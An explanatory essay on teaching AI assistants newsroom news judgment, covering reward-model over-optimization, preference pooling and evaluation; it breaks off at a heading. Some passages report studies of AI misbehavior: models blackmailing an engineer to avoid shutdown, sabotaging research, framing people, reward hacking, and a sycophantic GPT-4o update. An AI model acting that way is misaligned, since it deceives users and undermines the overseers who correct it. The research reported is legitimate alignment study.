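Better records won't remove every distortion. Kim and Lu also assigned news outlets to headlines at random, so the same headline might carry the Fox News logo for one person and the MSNBC logo for another. Participants chose headlines about 17 percent of the time when the logo belonged to an outlet on the other side of politics, and about 27 percent otherwise. Because the logos were assigned at random, the stories themselves can't explain this difference.

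The participants also had to read something. On a real site, readers can leave, and editors can change the next day's page in response to click counts. Even there, a click shows only that a reader chose that story over whatever else was on the screen.

### When the score rises and the judgment gets worse

Training an assistant against a reward model works well at first, but if the training goes on too long, the reward model's scores keep rising while the assistant's work gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimization.

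For example, suppose editors like a pitch to sound somewhat urgent, but dislike one that makes every agenda item sound like a scandal. Let *x* be the amount of alarming language in a pitch, and suppose its value to the editors is 4*x* − *x*². The editors compared only the assistant's early pitches, which were fairly dry, with *x* between 0 and 1. In that range, more alarming language always made a pitch better, and the reward model learned to score pitches as 3*x*.

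| Alarming language (*x*) | Reward model's score | Value to editors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | −5 |

Until *x* reaches 2, training against the score makes the pitches better. After that, each increase in *x* raises the score but makes the pitches worse. When *x* is 5, the pitches score highest in the table but are worse than the dry ones the assistant started with. The reward model was nearly right about every pitch that editors had compared, but the training then moved the assistant to pitches that no editor had seen.

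Random errors in the scores do much less damage. Suppose a reward model's errors are as large as the real differences between pitches but unrelated to them, and both follow bell curves. On average, the highest-scoring pitch out of ten will be only half as far above the mean as its score is. It will still be a good pitch, and the highest-scoring out of a thousand will be better. The serious harm comes from errors that the assistant can exploit repeatedly, such as when the reward model overrates pitches that contain the word "secret".

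Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores rose throughout, while the large model's score rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the problem less severe. Since no people judged the outputs, the experiment is better evidence for the general pattern of rise and fall than for the point at which an editor would start to object.

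In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, faults that nobody can check for against an answer key. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, its tests had looked good and trial users had seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released the update, much as a newsroom might overrule an editor who senses that something is wrong with a story.

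People can also overdo what a judge visibly prefers. Breed recalled that reporters on his Hearst paper mocked its patriotism by exaggerating it. Their stories had speakers "proclaim" things instead of just saying them, and might describe one "proudly clasping a flag to his heart". Breed suspected that the editors noticed, perhaps enjoyed it, and didn't tell the publisher. A reward model trained on the publisher's approval would probably have scored these stories highly.

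One partial remedy is to penalize the assistant for moving too far from how it wrote before the training, which in the example would keep *x* small. Another is to collect new comparisons as the assistant changes. A few editors comparing a pitch at *x* = 2 with one at *x* = 4 would expose the error at once. Ross, Bagnell and Gordon's remedy for imitation works similarly.

Neither remedy helps if the editors themselves fall for alarming pitches, because the reward model then correctly predicts verdicts that are wrong. The newsroom could reduce this risk by asking for the verdict later. An editor may be impressed on first reading "secret deal on restaurant license", but knows whether there was a deal once a reporter has spent an hour on it.

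### Verdicts or reasons

An intern might draw four different lessons from one rejected pitch, and the editor's reason for rejecting it should help by ruling out three of them. Some of the best recent evidence on whether reasons also help language models comes from research on a different kind of judgment. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Each test gives an AI agent a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

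Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests. The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept the responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and trained the model on about 10,000 of them. This in effect taught the model the right verdicts, and it reduced the rate only to 15 percent.

They then generated responses with extra instructions, for instance telling the model that it was deeply opposed to deception and thought carefully about the role of AI. They deleted the instructions before training, so that the model would learn to respond this way without them. The assistant had also done the right thing in the earlier responses, but now it explained its choice more often. In one response, it wrote that changing some performance data would mean falsifying records.

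| Training material | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Right actions in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Right actions with more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

In the advice conversations in the last two rows, a person has to decide whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant helps them think about it. The assistant itself faces no temptation. Even so, these conversations worked as well as the largest set of similar dilemmas, despite having about a twenty-eighth as much text, and gave the best overall result on a broader test of misbehavior.

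The advice barely helped without the last step in preparing it, in which Claude compared each response with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and rewrote the response to fit better.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrating the behavior alone, and that doing both seems to work best. Their experiments support this but don't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The extra instructions may have changed the responses' tone and care as well as adding explanations, and the rewriting may have changed some of the advice. A cleaner test would train one model on the full responses and another on the same responses with the reasons removed.

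The researchers in the study also tried selecting the training responses with the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude, which is a type of reward model. This worked even worse than simply checking that the assistant had behaved well. They think the preference model was poor at recognizing good behavior in such situations. Its scores were misleading even without heavy optimization, because the material was too unfamiliar.

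The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories described how the characters reached their decisions, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. It isn't clear which features of the stories mattered. A newsroom could try something similar with written accounts of how it made its own hard decisions, such as holding a story for a week or running one that the mayor had asked it to drop.

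Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging. Writing on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a summary in a statement of priorities, so it gives less detail than an experiment would. It is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues chose to write about methods that had generalized surprisingly well. They also report a failure of the kind Lindsey describes. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

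If the council newsroom's assistant generalized poorly, it would learn about the council and little else. After a year of corrections, it might know that the liquor license belongs near the top and still rank a school principal's contract with a cousin near the bottom. A verdict such as "license, second place" doesn't connect the two stories unless the editor adds the reason, which is that nobody else in town checks whether officials are doing favors for their families.

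There are two reasons to expect less from this in news than in Anthropic's experiments. First, Kutasov and colleagues were teaching a model to avoid things that almost everyone considers wrong. Second, they measured whether it blackmailed people, which is a much coarser question than whether a license matters more than a water bill. A model could learn from a hundred well-written reasons that accountability matters and still not know how heavily to weigh it against household impact.

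The reasons were also unusually good because Claude wrote them to agree with a single constitution. Editors' reasons come from different people with different ideas of the job, and some are pretexts. Breed found that when a story went against policy, editors changed it and blamed a lack of time or space. An assistant trained on those explanations would wrongly learn that stories embarrassing the publisher's friends are changed for lack of space.

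The newsroom can catch some pretexts with a follow-up question. If an editor rejects a story for lack of space, the newsroom could use the feedback form to ask whether the story should run tomorrow, when there is room. Checking the assistant's own reasons is harder. Lindsey reports growing concern at Anthropic that more of its models' thinking takes place without appearing in what they write. An assistant that has learned to give good reasons for its rankings may therefore still rank stories on some other basis.

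A small experiment could test whether editors' reasons help an assistant learn to judge news. Editors could add a one-sentence reason to each of their next 200 corrections. The developer could then train one assistant on the corrections alone and another on the corrections with the reasons, and have both rank the school board's agendas, which neither was trained on. If the second assistant learned something general from the reasons, its rankings should be closer to the editors' own.

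## Deciding whose judgment to follow

All of these methods learn from somebody's judgments, and the newsroom's two editors still disagree about the third story. A developer who trains the assistant on both editors' judgments has to decide what it should do when those judgments conflict. A company that sells one assistant to hundreds of newsrooms has the same problem on a larger scale, since editors in other towns and countries may want quite different things from the news.

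### What journalists in different countries share

We can't tell from Shoemaker and Cohen's ten-country study whether journalists in different countries agree with one another, because participants ranked headlines from their own local paper. To find out, researchers have to give journalists in several countries the same material.

Thomas Patterson and Wolfgang Donsbach surveyed journalists in Britain, Germany, Italy, Sweden and the United States, asking them how they would handle the same invented stories. The journalists' political views helped predict their decisions. *Political News Journalists* (Donsbach and Patterson, 2009) explains that a study of one country cannot show how far such a link depends on that country's media and politics. Journalists in these countries also differed over how important it is to analyze events, take sides, entertain people and criticize the powerful. *Subjective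 objectivity* (Donsbach and Klett, 1993) found that journalists in four of the countries meant different things by "objectivity", so an assistant told to "be objective" would need to know whose definition to use.

Other experiments found more agreement. In *What makes party messages fit for reporting*, Helfer and Van Aelst showed Swiss and Dutch journalists fictional press releases from political parties, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. But both countries are small and wealthy and have many parties, so their journalists may have similar habits.

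In *Searching for Meaning*, Zhong (2006) asked 60 American and 60 Chinese journalists to write news stories from the same packets of material. Some details had the appeal that journalism textbooks describe, such as conflict or proximity, while others mattered mainly because of cultural values or political ideology. Both groups used more details of the first kind than the second, and both considered a source's social status. Overall, Zhong found more similarities than differences between the groups. The published version, *How journalists think while they write* (Zhong and Newhagen, 2009), suggests that journalistic standards may be globalizing.

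However, Zhong had already chosen the topics, so the experiment tested which details journalists put into a story, not which stories they would cover. The participants were also writing for a researcher instead of their own editors, which could matter a lot in China. Chinese newspapers have had to please both the government and the market since press reforms. Huan (2016), in *Leaders or readers, whom to please?*, studied the papers' policy documents, editorial meetings and articles, and interviewed their journalists. The papers emphasized eliteness and positivity to please leaders, and personalization and negativity to please readers. A model trained on such a paper's archive would learn a mixture of these emphases, which may not match what any of the paper's journalists would choose.

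Foreign news also combines shared and local priorities. The United States accounts for about 18 percent of news mentions around the world, while China and the leading Western European and Middle Eastern countries get about 3 to 5 percent each. On 35 popular news sites in ten languages, the United States was by far the most prominent country, except on the French and Arabic sites. News outlets might share a belief that powerful countries matter more, but they might also rely on the same international news agencies, whose presence helps explain which countries get covered. Chang, Wang and Chen compared 26 days of foreign news on China's CCTV and the American network ABC in *The Social Construction of International Imagery in the Post-Cold War Era*, and found that each network presented the world from its own country's position.

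### What journalists think their job is

The largest body of evidence concerns journalists' beliefs about their role. *WJS3 Methodology*, by Lauerer and Grünewald, describes the third wave of the Worlds of Journalism Study, which surveyed 32,354 journalists in 75 countries. They rated the importance of 24 roles from 1 to 5. In *Perceptions of Journalistic Roles*, Hanitzsch, Hamada and colleagues combined some of these ratings into four scores. Because people in some countries rate everything as important, the researchers subtracted each country's average across the four scores from each score. A positive result therefore means that a country's journalists rated that role above their average for the four.

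The table leaves out the fourth score, which covers advocacy and influencing opinion.

| Country | Monitoring power and informing voters | Supporting the government and its leaders | Entertainment, popular news and everyday advice | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1.31 | −1.38 | −0.09 | 4% |
| United States | 1.01 | −1.09 | 0.45 | 8% |
| Germany | 1.01 | −1.36 | 0.76 | 16% |
| China | −0.58 | 0.76 | −0.05 | 71% |
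| United Arab Emirates | −0.83 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 85% |
| Average of all countries | 0.48 | −0.84 | 0.16 | |

China and the United Arab Emirates were the only countries where support for the government had a positive score. Journalists elsewhere broadly agreed that this role matters least, but they differed about the other roles. The two editors' argument over the third story is partly about choosing between the first and third columns, since news about water bills is close to advice for daily life. Danish journalists scored monitoring 1.40 points above the everyday role, and German journalists only 0.25 points above it, so the license story might be easier to argue for in Denmark.

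Journalists in very different systems state some of the same goals. On average, they rated countering disinformation 4.50 out of 5 in China, 4.24 in the United States and 4.13 in the United Arab Emirates. But a journalist in Beijing and one in Chicago could both rate it 5 and disagree about which statements are disinformation.

The survey measured journalists' beliefs about their job, which can differ from what they do at work. Many of the journalists invited also never answered. If Danes who care about investigating the powerful were more likely to reply, the score for Denmark is too high. In countries where the authorities watch journalists, people may have given the safe answer. These problems probably don't account for the whole gap between Denmark and China, but they may account for the smaller gaps between democracies.

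### Outlets in the same country

Even editors at papers with the same owner can judge news differently. Chua reports having had "very different news judgement" at the Asian Wall Street Journal from the editors of The Wall Street Journal in New York. The Asian paper's readers wanted stories about Asia that would have seemed marginal in the United States, and they cared less about weekend events in New York.

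Some outlets that look very different may rank stories alike. Spangher and colleagues trained a separate model on the homepage layouts of each of several American outlets. They then assembled a list of 1,000 articles from each of nine of these outlets and had every model sort every list. The lists were similar in topic, length and date. The models for Fox News and Mother Jones, a left-leaning magazine, were one of the pairs that agreed most, although the two outlets' articles differed in content.

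The agreement between the two models doesn't yet show that editors at Fox News and Mother Jones think alike. No editor from either outlet ranked the articles, so nobody knows whether the models' rankings match the editors' own. The Fox News model predicted layouts poorly even on Fox's own homepage, with an F1 score of 39 out of 100, compared with 63 for Mother Jones. If both models had mostly learned a pattern common to all homepages, such as prominent stories having more text, they would agree whatever the editors believed. The researchers also tested only US-based websites.

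The models also ranked stories that editors had already chosen to publish. Editors at both outlets might rank a corruption scandal above a recipe, while one outlet mostly looks for scandals among Democrats and the other among Republicans. Much of their disagreement about news may therefore lie in the difference in content.

### How pooling picks a winner

The simplest approach for a developer is to pool everyone's comparisons and train a single reward model on them. The training procedure then works as a voting rule, although this approach can look neutral.

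Suppose five editors compare three items from the council's agenda. Three rank the liquor license first, the police settlement second and the library appointments third. The other two think the license is just gossip, so they rank the settlement first, the appointments second and the license last. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colors instead of stories. The table gives the share of editors who prefer the item in each row to the item in each column.

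| | To the settlement | To the license | To the library | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police settlement | | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Liquor license | 60% | | 60% | 60% |
| Library appointments | 0% | 40% | | 20% |

Most editors rank the license first, so it would win a vote against either of the other items. But a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula gives the settlement the highest score. It predicts that about 58 percent of the editors prefer the settlement to the license, when 60 percent actually prefer the license.

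*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this happens in general. When judges differ in ways that the model's data doesn't record, ordinary preference learning ranks items by their Borda count, a voting score that is the average in the last column.

When a developer fits the scores, raising an item's score improves the fit if the item wins more often than the model predicts, and lowering it improves the fit if the item wins less often. The fit is best when each item's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. An item with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, because the formula gives it a better chance against every opponent. The scores therefore rank the items in the same order as their actual win rates.

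The missing information here is which editor made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such information "hidden context". A model given the editors' names could learn both rankings exactly, but without them it has to merge the two.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a separate score for each item. A real reward model uses one set of parameters to compute every score from the item's text. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a further result about models that compute scores from a fixed set of features. Such a model can rank one item below another even when every judge prefers the first, because the parameters that best fit the other comparisons may get that pair wrong.

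### Why pooling is a value choice

The Borda count is a reasonable choice because it ranks highly the items that everybody finds fairly good, such as the settlement, which all five editors put first or second. A newsroom that wants a front page its whole staff can accept might choose this rule deliberately. But as Halpern and colleagues note, critics object that it ranks bland options above distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. If stories about favors usually divide the editors, the assistant will keep ranking them below stories that no editor objects to.

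The result also depends on what else the editors compare. Without the library appointments, the license beats the settlement by 60 percent to 40. Keeping them and adding five more routine appointments that the editors rank the same way raises the settlement's average to about 91 percent and leaves the license's at 60. So whoever decides how many routine items to include also influences which of the two stories leads.

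Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, to remove what they assume is noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that the model then ranks items by how many of these votes they win. In this example, that changes the top story to the license. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every way of learning from preferences implies some rule for collective decisions, so none is neutral about values.

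The editors can also manipulate the Borda count. If the three who favor the license falsely claim that the library appointments matter more than the settlement, the settlement's average falls to 40 percent and the license wins with 60 percent. But the appointments' average rises to 50 percent, so the assistant learns that a routine appointment deserves more attention than a $310,000 settlement with the police.

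Finally, votes don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training on their votes teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant annoys the 80 percent who don't need it, a loss of 1 point each, and helps the others by 20 points each. Users would then vote 80 to 20 against mentioning it, even though mentioning it does more good on average (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2). More votes wouldn't help, because the researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

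### When majorities form a cycle

A newsroom that distrusts the Borda count might prefer to follow the majority on every pair of stories, but the majority preferences can contradict one another. Suppose the newsroom grows to three desks, which rank three stories for the last place on the page: A, the water rates; B, the liquor license; and C, the four-way stop.

| Desk | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
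| City hall | A | B | C |
| Investigations | B | C | A |
| Neighborhoods | C | A | B |

The city hall and neighborhoods desks prefer story A to story B. City hall and investigations prefer B to C, and investigations and neighborhoods prefer C to A. Each desk's ranking is consistent, but whichever story the newsroom picks, two of the three desks prefer the same alternative. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet.

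If the chief editor settles the matter with two votes in a row, the result depends on the order. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the story left out of the first vote always wins the second. If A faces B first, for example, A wins and then loses to C. A chief editor who knows the desks' rankings can therefore choose any of the three and still claim to have followed the majority.

A reward model can't represent the cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. Each story wins half of its comparisons on average, so the model gives all three the same score. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although two desks in three prefer the same story.

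If three desks ranked three stories at random, a cycle would occur once in 18 times. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. This is less of a problem in a newsroom, because real editors agree about many items, and a cycle among the road salt, library board and email supplier stories doesn't matter if none of them will run. Cycles are most likely to cause trouble near the cutoff, where the stories are close and the editors apply different standards.

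Halpern and colleagues describe a method, called a maximal lottery, that avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily by choosing at random with suitable probabilities. Each of the three stories would get the place with a probability of one third. Over a year of such disputes, every desk would get its first choice about equally often. But when one story beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so if the same 60 percent of editors prevailed every night, the stories preferred by the other 40 percent would never get the place.

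### Keeping the judges apart

A developer can avoid much of this by keeping the judges separate, for example by training one model per outlet, as in the town with two papers. This also lets each newsroom answer for its own assistant. But the two editors who disagree about the license work at the same paper, so its model would still pool their votes. A small outlet may also have too few past decisions to train on, and this approach doesn't help residents whom no local outlet covers well.

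The developer could instead tell the model whose judgment to predict. Gordon, Patel and colleagues built such a system in *Jury Learning* (2022) for deciding whether online comments are toxic. It learned to predict how each person who had rated comments would rate a new one. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted the same rating for everyone.

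A newsroom could use this to predict what the first editor would choose tonight and what the colleague would choose. The model needs enough ratings from each editor, which a new hire won't have supplied, and somebody still has to decide which editor's predicted choices to follow.

Another option is to predict the spread of opinion. Suppose every editor would give the water rates 3 out of 5, while half would give the license 5 and half 1. Both items average 3, but an assistant that shows the spread can alert the newsroom that editors disagree about the license and need to discuss it.

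Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this idea on chatbot responses. Some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and the researchers trained models on the combined choices without labeling which criterion each rater had used. One model attributed much more of the variation to hidden context on the combined data than on either half alone, so it had detected the conflict. The researchers then had another model score each response by the low end of its predicted range. It ranked a harmful response above a safe one in 13 percent of test cases, compared with 25 percent for an ordinary reward model, and was almost as good at recognizing helpful responses.

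That cautious rule makes sense for avoiding harmful answers, but it would hide the liquor license, which half the editors rate at 1. For finding leads, the high end of the range is probably a better guide. The assistant should show any item that at least one desk considers a top story, because a reporter can discard a weak lead in an hour but can't pursue one that nobody sees.

Gordon and colleagues object that a developer can see from a spread of votes how many people disagree, but not who they are or why they disagree. If the 20 percent who want a story all live next to the junction it is about, their votes may deserve more weight than if they lived all over town.

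### Choosing a jury

They propose having a system's users choose a jury by deciding how many seats go to people with particular characteristics. The software fills the seats at random from the people who rated the training data, predicts each juror's rating, and repeats this with many juries of the same composition to get an overall verdict.

In a test, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times the share of non-White members that the data would have supplied by default, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed 14 percent of the decisions about comments, although the experiment doesn't show that the new decisions were better. The figure of 31.5 also suggests that very few non-binary people had rated comments, in which case a handful of them would be representing all non-binary people.

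The council newsroom's jury might have two seats for each desk and three for residents. This makes the choice of judges visible, so people can argue about it. But whoever assigns the seats has a lot of power, and people who never rated anything can't serve. If readers chose their own juries, some would probably pick people who already agree with them and never see the license story. The jurors also don't talk to one another. The first editor accepted the license story after hearing the colleague's argument, and a prediction based on the editor's earlier ratings would not have reflected that change.

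### Whether every newsroom deserves to be copied

When a whole newsroom agrees and is wrong, the problem is harder than when judges disagree. Chua's example of such a blind spot was The New York Times's poor coverage of LGBT New Yorkers. Suppose a developer had trained an assistant on the Times's editors in 1975. If nearly all of them passed over the same stories, their kappa on those stories would have been high, and so would the assistant's test scores.

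One argument for copying newsrooms' judgments anyway is that somebody has to decide which ones to correct, and a software developer is a poor candidate. Editors know their town, and readers can complain to them or cancel a subscription. If a developer adjusts the rankings without telling readers, they may not know who is responsible.

The Times example also counts against copying only the best newsrooms. A developer in 1975 who wanted to learn from the most respected papers would probably have started with the Times and left out the small papers that gay people published for themselves. Copying many newsrooms, including ones that look eccentric, makes it more likely that at least one of them covers what the others miss.

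However, respecting editors' judgment doesn't require preserving their blind spots, because a blind spot isn't a considered judgment. Some editors may have assumed that few of their readers were gay, or that nothing newsworthy was happening in gay neighborhoods. They could have tested these factual beliefs with a few weeks of reporting. Other editors may have known the facts and thought that such stories didn't belong in the paper. That is a position about values, which better information might not have changed.

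The case for deferring to a newsroom is also weaker where its journalists can't choose freely. If a paper leaves out a story because its editors fear arrest, a model trained on its archive copies the government's judgment rather than the editors'. The editors may welcome an assistant that would have ranked the story first, or they may find it dangerous to have.

A reasonable compromise is to copy a newsroom's priorities but check the factual assumptions behind them. None of the methods described here does this checking automatically. Pooling, spreads and juries all rely on existing ratings, so they can't recover the views of people whom nobody asked.

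The council newsroom could ask 20 residents from parts of town it rarely covers to rank the items on 30 old agendas, then look for items that the residents ranked near the top and both editors ranked near the bottom. A reporter could spend a day on each of the five items with the largest differences. If the reporting turns up something the editors hadn't known and they change their rankings, the assistant should learn from the new rankings. If the editors read the reporting and still wouldn't run the story, they are exercising news judgment, which the residents can dispute.

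## Testing whether the judgment has been learned

Suppose the newsroom has decided which editors' judgment to follow and trained its assistant on their rankings of 200 old agendas. If the assistant ranks the same 200 agendas almost exactly as the editors did, it may have learned what they look for, or it may have memorized the answers. To find out which, the newsroom has to test the assistant on cases it hasn't seen, and a case can be new in several ways.

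| Test | What a good result suggests | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Agendas from after the training period | The assistant didn't just memorize old decisions | It copies the paper's bad habits along with the good ones |
| Kinds of event missing from the training data | It learned more than a list of topics | The next surprise may be stranger |
| Another outlet or type of document | It doesn't depend on one paper's wording or format | Both outlets may have the same blind spot |
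| Blind comparison by editors | Editors like its choices as much as a colleague's | Editors and assistant may miss the same stories |
| Pairs of cases that differ in one detail | That detail doesn't sway it | Details that nobody thought to vary may sway it |

### New dates, events and formats

The newsroom should hold back its most recent agendas for testing, rather than a random selection of them. With a random split, the second hearing on the 180 apartments could be in the training data and the third in the test, so the assistant could score well just by recognizing the project.

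In the San Francisco study, Spangher and colleagues trained their model on policy items from before 2021 and tested it on later ones. When the model picked ten items per meeting, it found 64 percent of those that the Chronicle covered. Ten random picks from a typical meeting of 50 to 60 items would find a fifth at most. When the researchers removed 2020 from the training data, the model found only 53 percent, but removing the three years before that made almost no further difference. Items about Covid were the hardest to predict. The Chronicle's other habits were apparently stable enough for a model to learn from old decisions, but it couldn't learn from them which pandemic items the paper would cover.

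A newsroom can create such a gap on purpose by removing every lawsuit settlement from the training data, then check where the assistant ranks the $310,000 one. If the settlement drops from first place to eighth, the original assistant had probably learned that settlements are news without learning why.

A change of format can separate models that otherwise look equally good. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to read a short description of a management study and predict which of four tiers of journal had published it. On new descriptions in the same style, GPT-4.1 was right 55 percent of the time and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano 57.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When the researchers cut the descriptions down to brief statements of the idea, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell to 49 percent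 and the smaller model's to 33. The council newsroom could test its assistant the same way by giving it only the clerk's one-line titles.

A low score at another outlet is harder to interpret. GPT-4, which Spangher and colleagues hadn't trained on the Chronicle's choices, overlooked a local scooter ban and the renaming of a street. Overlooking these stories is poor judgment for a San Francisco paper, but a national paper might be right to do so.

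### Rare stories

Most documents that reach a newsroom aren't news, so a filter's results are much worse than its accuracy suggests. Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 documents are newsworthy, and a filter correctly classifies 90 percent of both the newsworthy documents and the rest. It would flag 180 newsworthy documents and 980 that aren't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Newsworthy (200) | 180 | 20 |
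| Not newsworthy (9,800) | 980 | 8,820 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flagged documents, or 15.5 percent, are newsworthy. Overall accuracy does not help us judge the filter, because a program that flagged nothing would be right on 98 percent of the documents.

Test samples often contain too many newsworthy items, which hides the problem. The San Francisco model's F1 of 58.9 came from a sample in which a third of the items were newsworthy. On all 2,490 items from the test period, of which the Chronicle had covered 180, its F1 was 25.1. Most of this drop comes from the lower share of newsworthy items. A model with precision and recall of 58.9 percent on the first sample would have an F1 of about 28 on the full set, even if it were just as good at the task.

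The filter in the table would have to reject 98.2 percent of the dull documents for half of its flags to be good while it still finds 180 stories. Language models have been weak at rejecting things. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists, who judged AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. Three models using the same scale put nearly everything in its upper middle, and their ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists'. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores barely helped. Gong and colleagues tested 11 leading models without special training, and six of them never put a study in the lowest tier, where a quarter of the studies belonged. Training seems to help, since a reward model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' preferences clearly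 outperformed the untrained models.

A test should score missed stories and flagged dull items separately, because a miss usually does far more harm than a false alarm. F1 doesn't distinguish between them. A filter with 30 percent precision and 90 percent recall has an F1 of 45 percent, and so does a filter with 90 percent precision and 30 percent recall, which misses seven stories in ten. If an editor would read 50 dull items to avoid missing one good story, the assistant should flag anything with at least a 2 percent chance of being a good story.

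Recall also counts every miss equally, so the newsroom should list by name the major stories that the assistant missed. In the table, 20 of the 8,840 unflagged documents are newsworthy, so someone reading them at random would go through about 440 for each missed story. It would be quicker to start with stories that rival outlets ran and documents that narrowly missed being flagged.

### Reading a score when editors disagree

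Whether a score is good depends on the agreement ceiling. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with people on 14 published annotation tasks. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, their average agreement with each other was 0.61 (on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance), and all but the oldest model agreed with people at 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, people's agreement with each other was 0.28, and the models' agreement with people was 0.29 to 0.44. A model score of 0.35 would therefore be worse than a person's on the first group of tasks and better on the second.

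Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this comparison into a procedure. At least three editors rate the same 50 to 100 items. For each editor, the newsroom checks, item by item, whether the assistant's rating or that editor's is closer to the other editors' ratings. The assistant passes if it does at least as well as half or more of the editors, with a small allowance for being cheaper. At least one language model passed on nine of the ten datasets that the researchers tried.

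However, the procedure rewards an assistant for making typical decisions. Suppose two editors and the assistant all reject a story about the council's new email supplier. A third editor notices that the supplier shares an address with the mayor's campaign treasurer, and wants the story on the front page. When the newsroom compares her and the assistant with the other two editors, the assistant matches both and she matches neither, so her good decision counts in the assistant's favor. Over 100 items, an editor who spots three stories that the other editors miss will score lower than an assistant that misses all three, if their other decisions are the same. Calderon and colleagues suggest variants that compare the model with a single expert or give weight to minority opinions, which would help if the newsroom knew whose lone opinions to trust.

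The newsroom could test for this skill by collecting old items that only one editor wanted to pursue and checking whether the assistant ranks the ones that became real stories above the ones that came to nothing. The test should include the failures because an assistant that flagged anything odd would pass without them.

Good overall agreement can also hide a specific weakness. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), ten language models and a panel of human experts scored proposals by teams that had used AI at different stages of their work. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts', and both sets of scores indicated that AI had helped. But the experts rated proposals from teams given AI late as less original, while the models' scores showed no such difference.

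Easy pairs inflate a model's score just as they inflate editors' agreement. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) reports that all five models tested were right on every pair in three subject areas, including books and brands. People had also agreed on all of those pairs. The benchmark excluded pairs on which fewer than 60 percent of the experts agreed.

A model can beat professionals when the test scores both against a record of where studies were published. Gong and colleagues had 48 journal editors and editorial board members guess the tiers of the management studies. Their majority vote was right 41.6 percent of the time, and the best trained model was right 59.2 percent of the time. But the right answer was the tier of the journal that had published the full article, and the descriptions left out the methods and results. The model was better at guessing what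 prestigious journals publish, which doesn't show that it was better at recognizing good research.

Narrower definitions can raise both human and machine scores. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested a system made by their company, Forum AI, that judges whether AI answers about politics are neutral. Experts wrote detailed rules with examples, and the company revised the rules until people applied them consistently. Two other experts then reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.72, and the system scored an F1 of 0.86 against the final human verdicts.

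On a related task, spotting bad sources, Forum AI's system agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for two AI agents without expert guidance. But those agents had to invent their own standards from a minimal description, so the gap partly reflects how well they guessed the experts' definitions. Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that a different panel might have set a different target.

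### Blind comparisons

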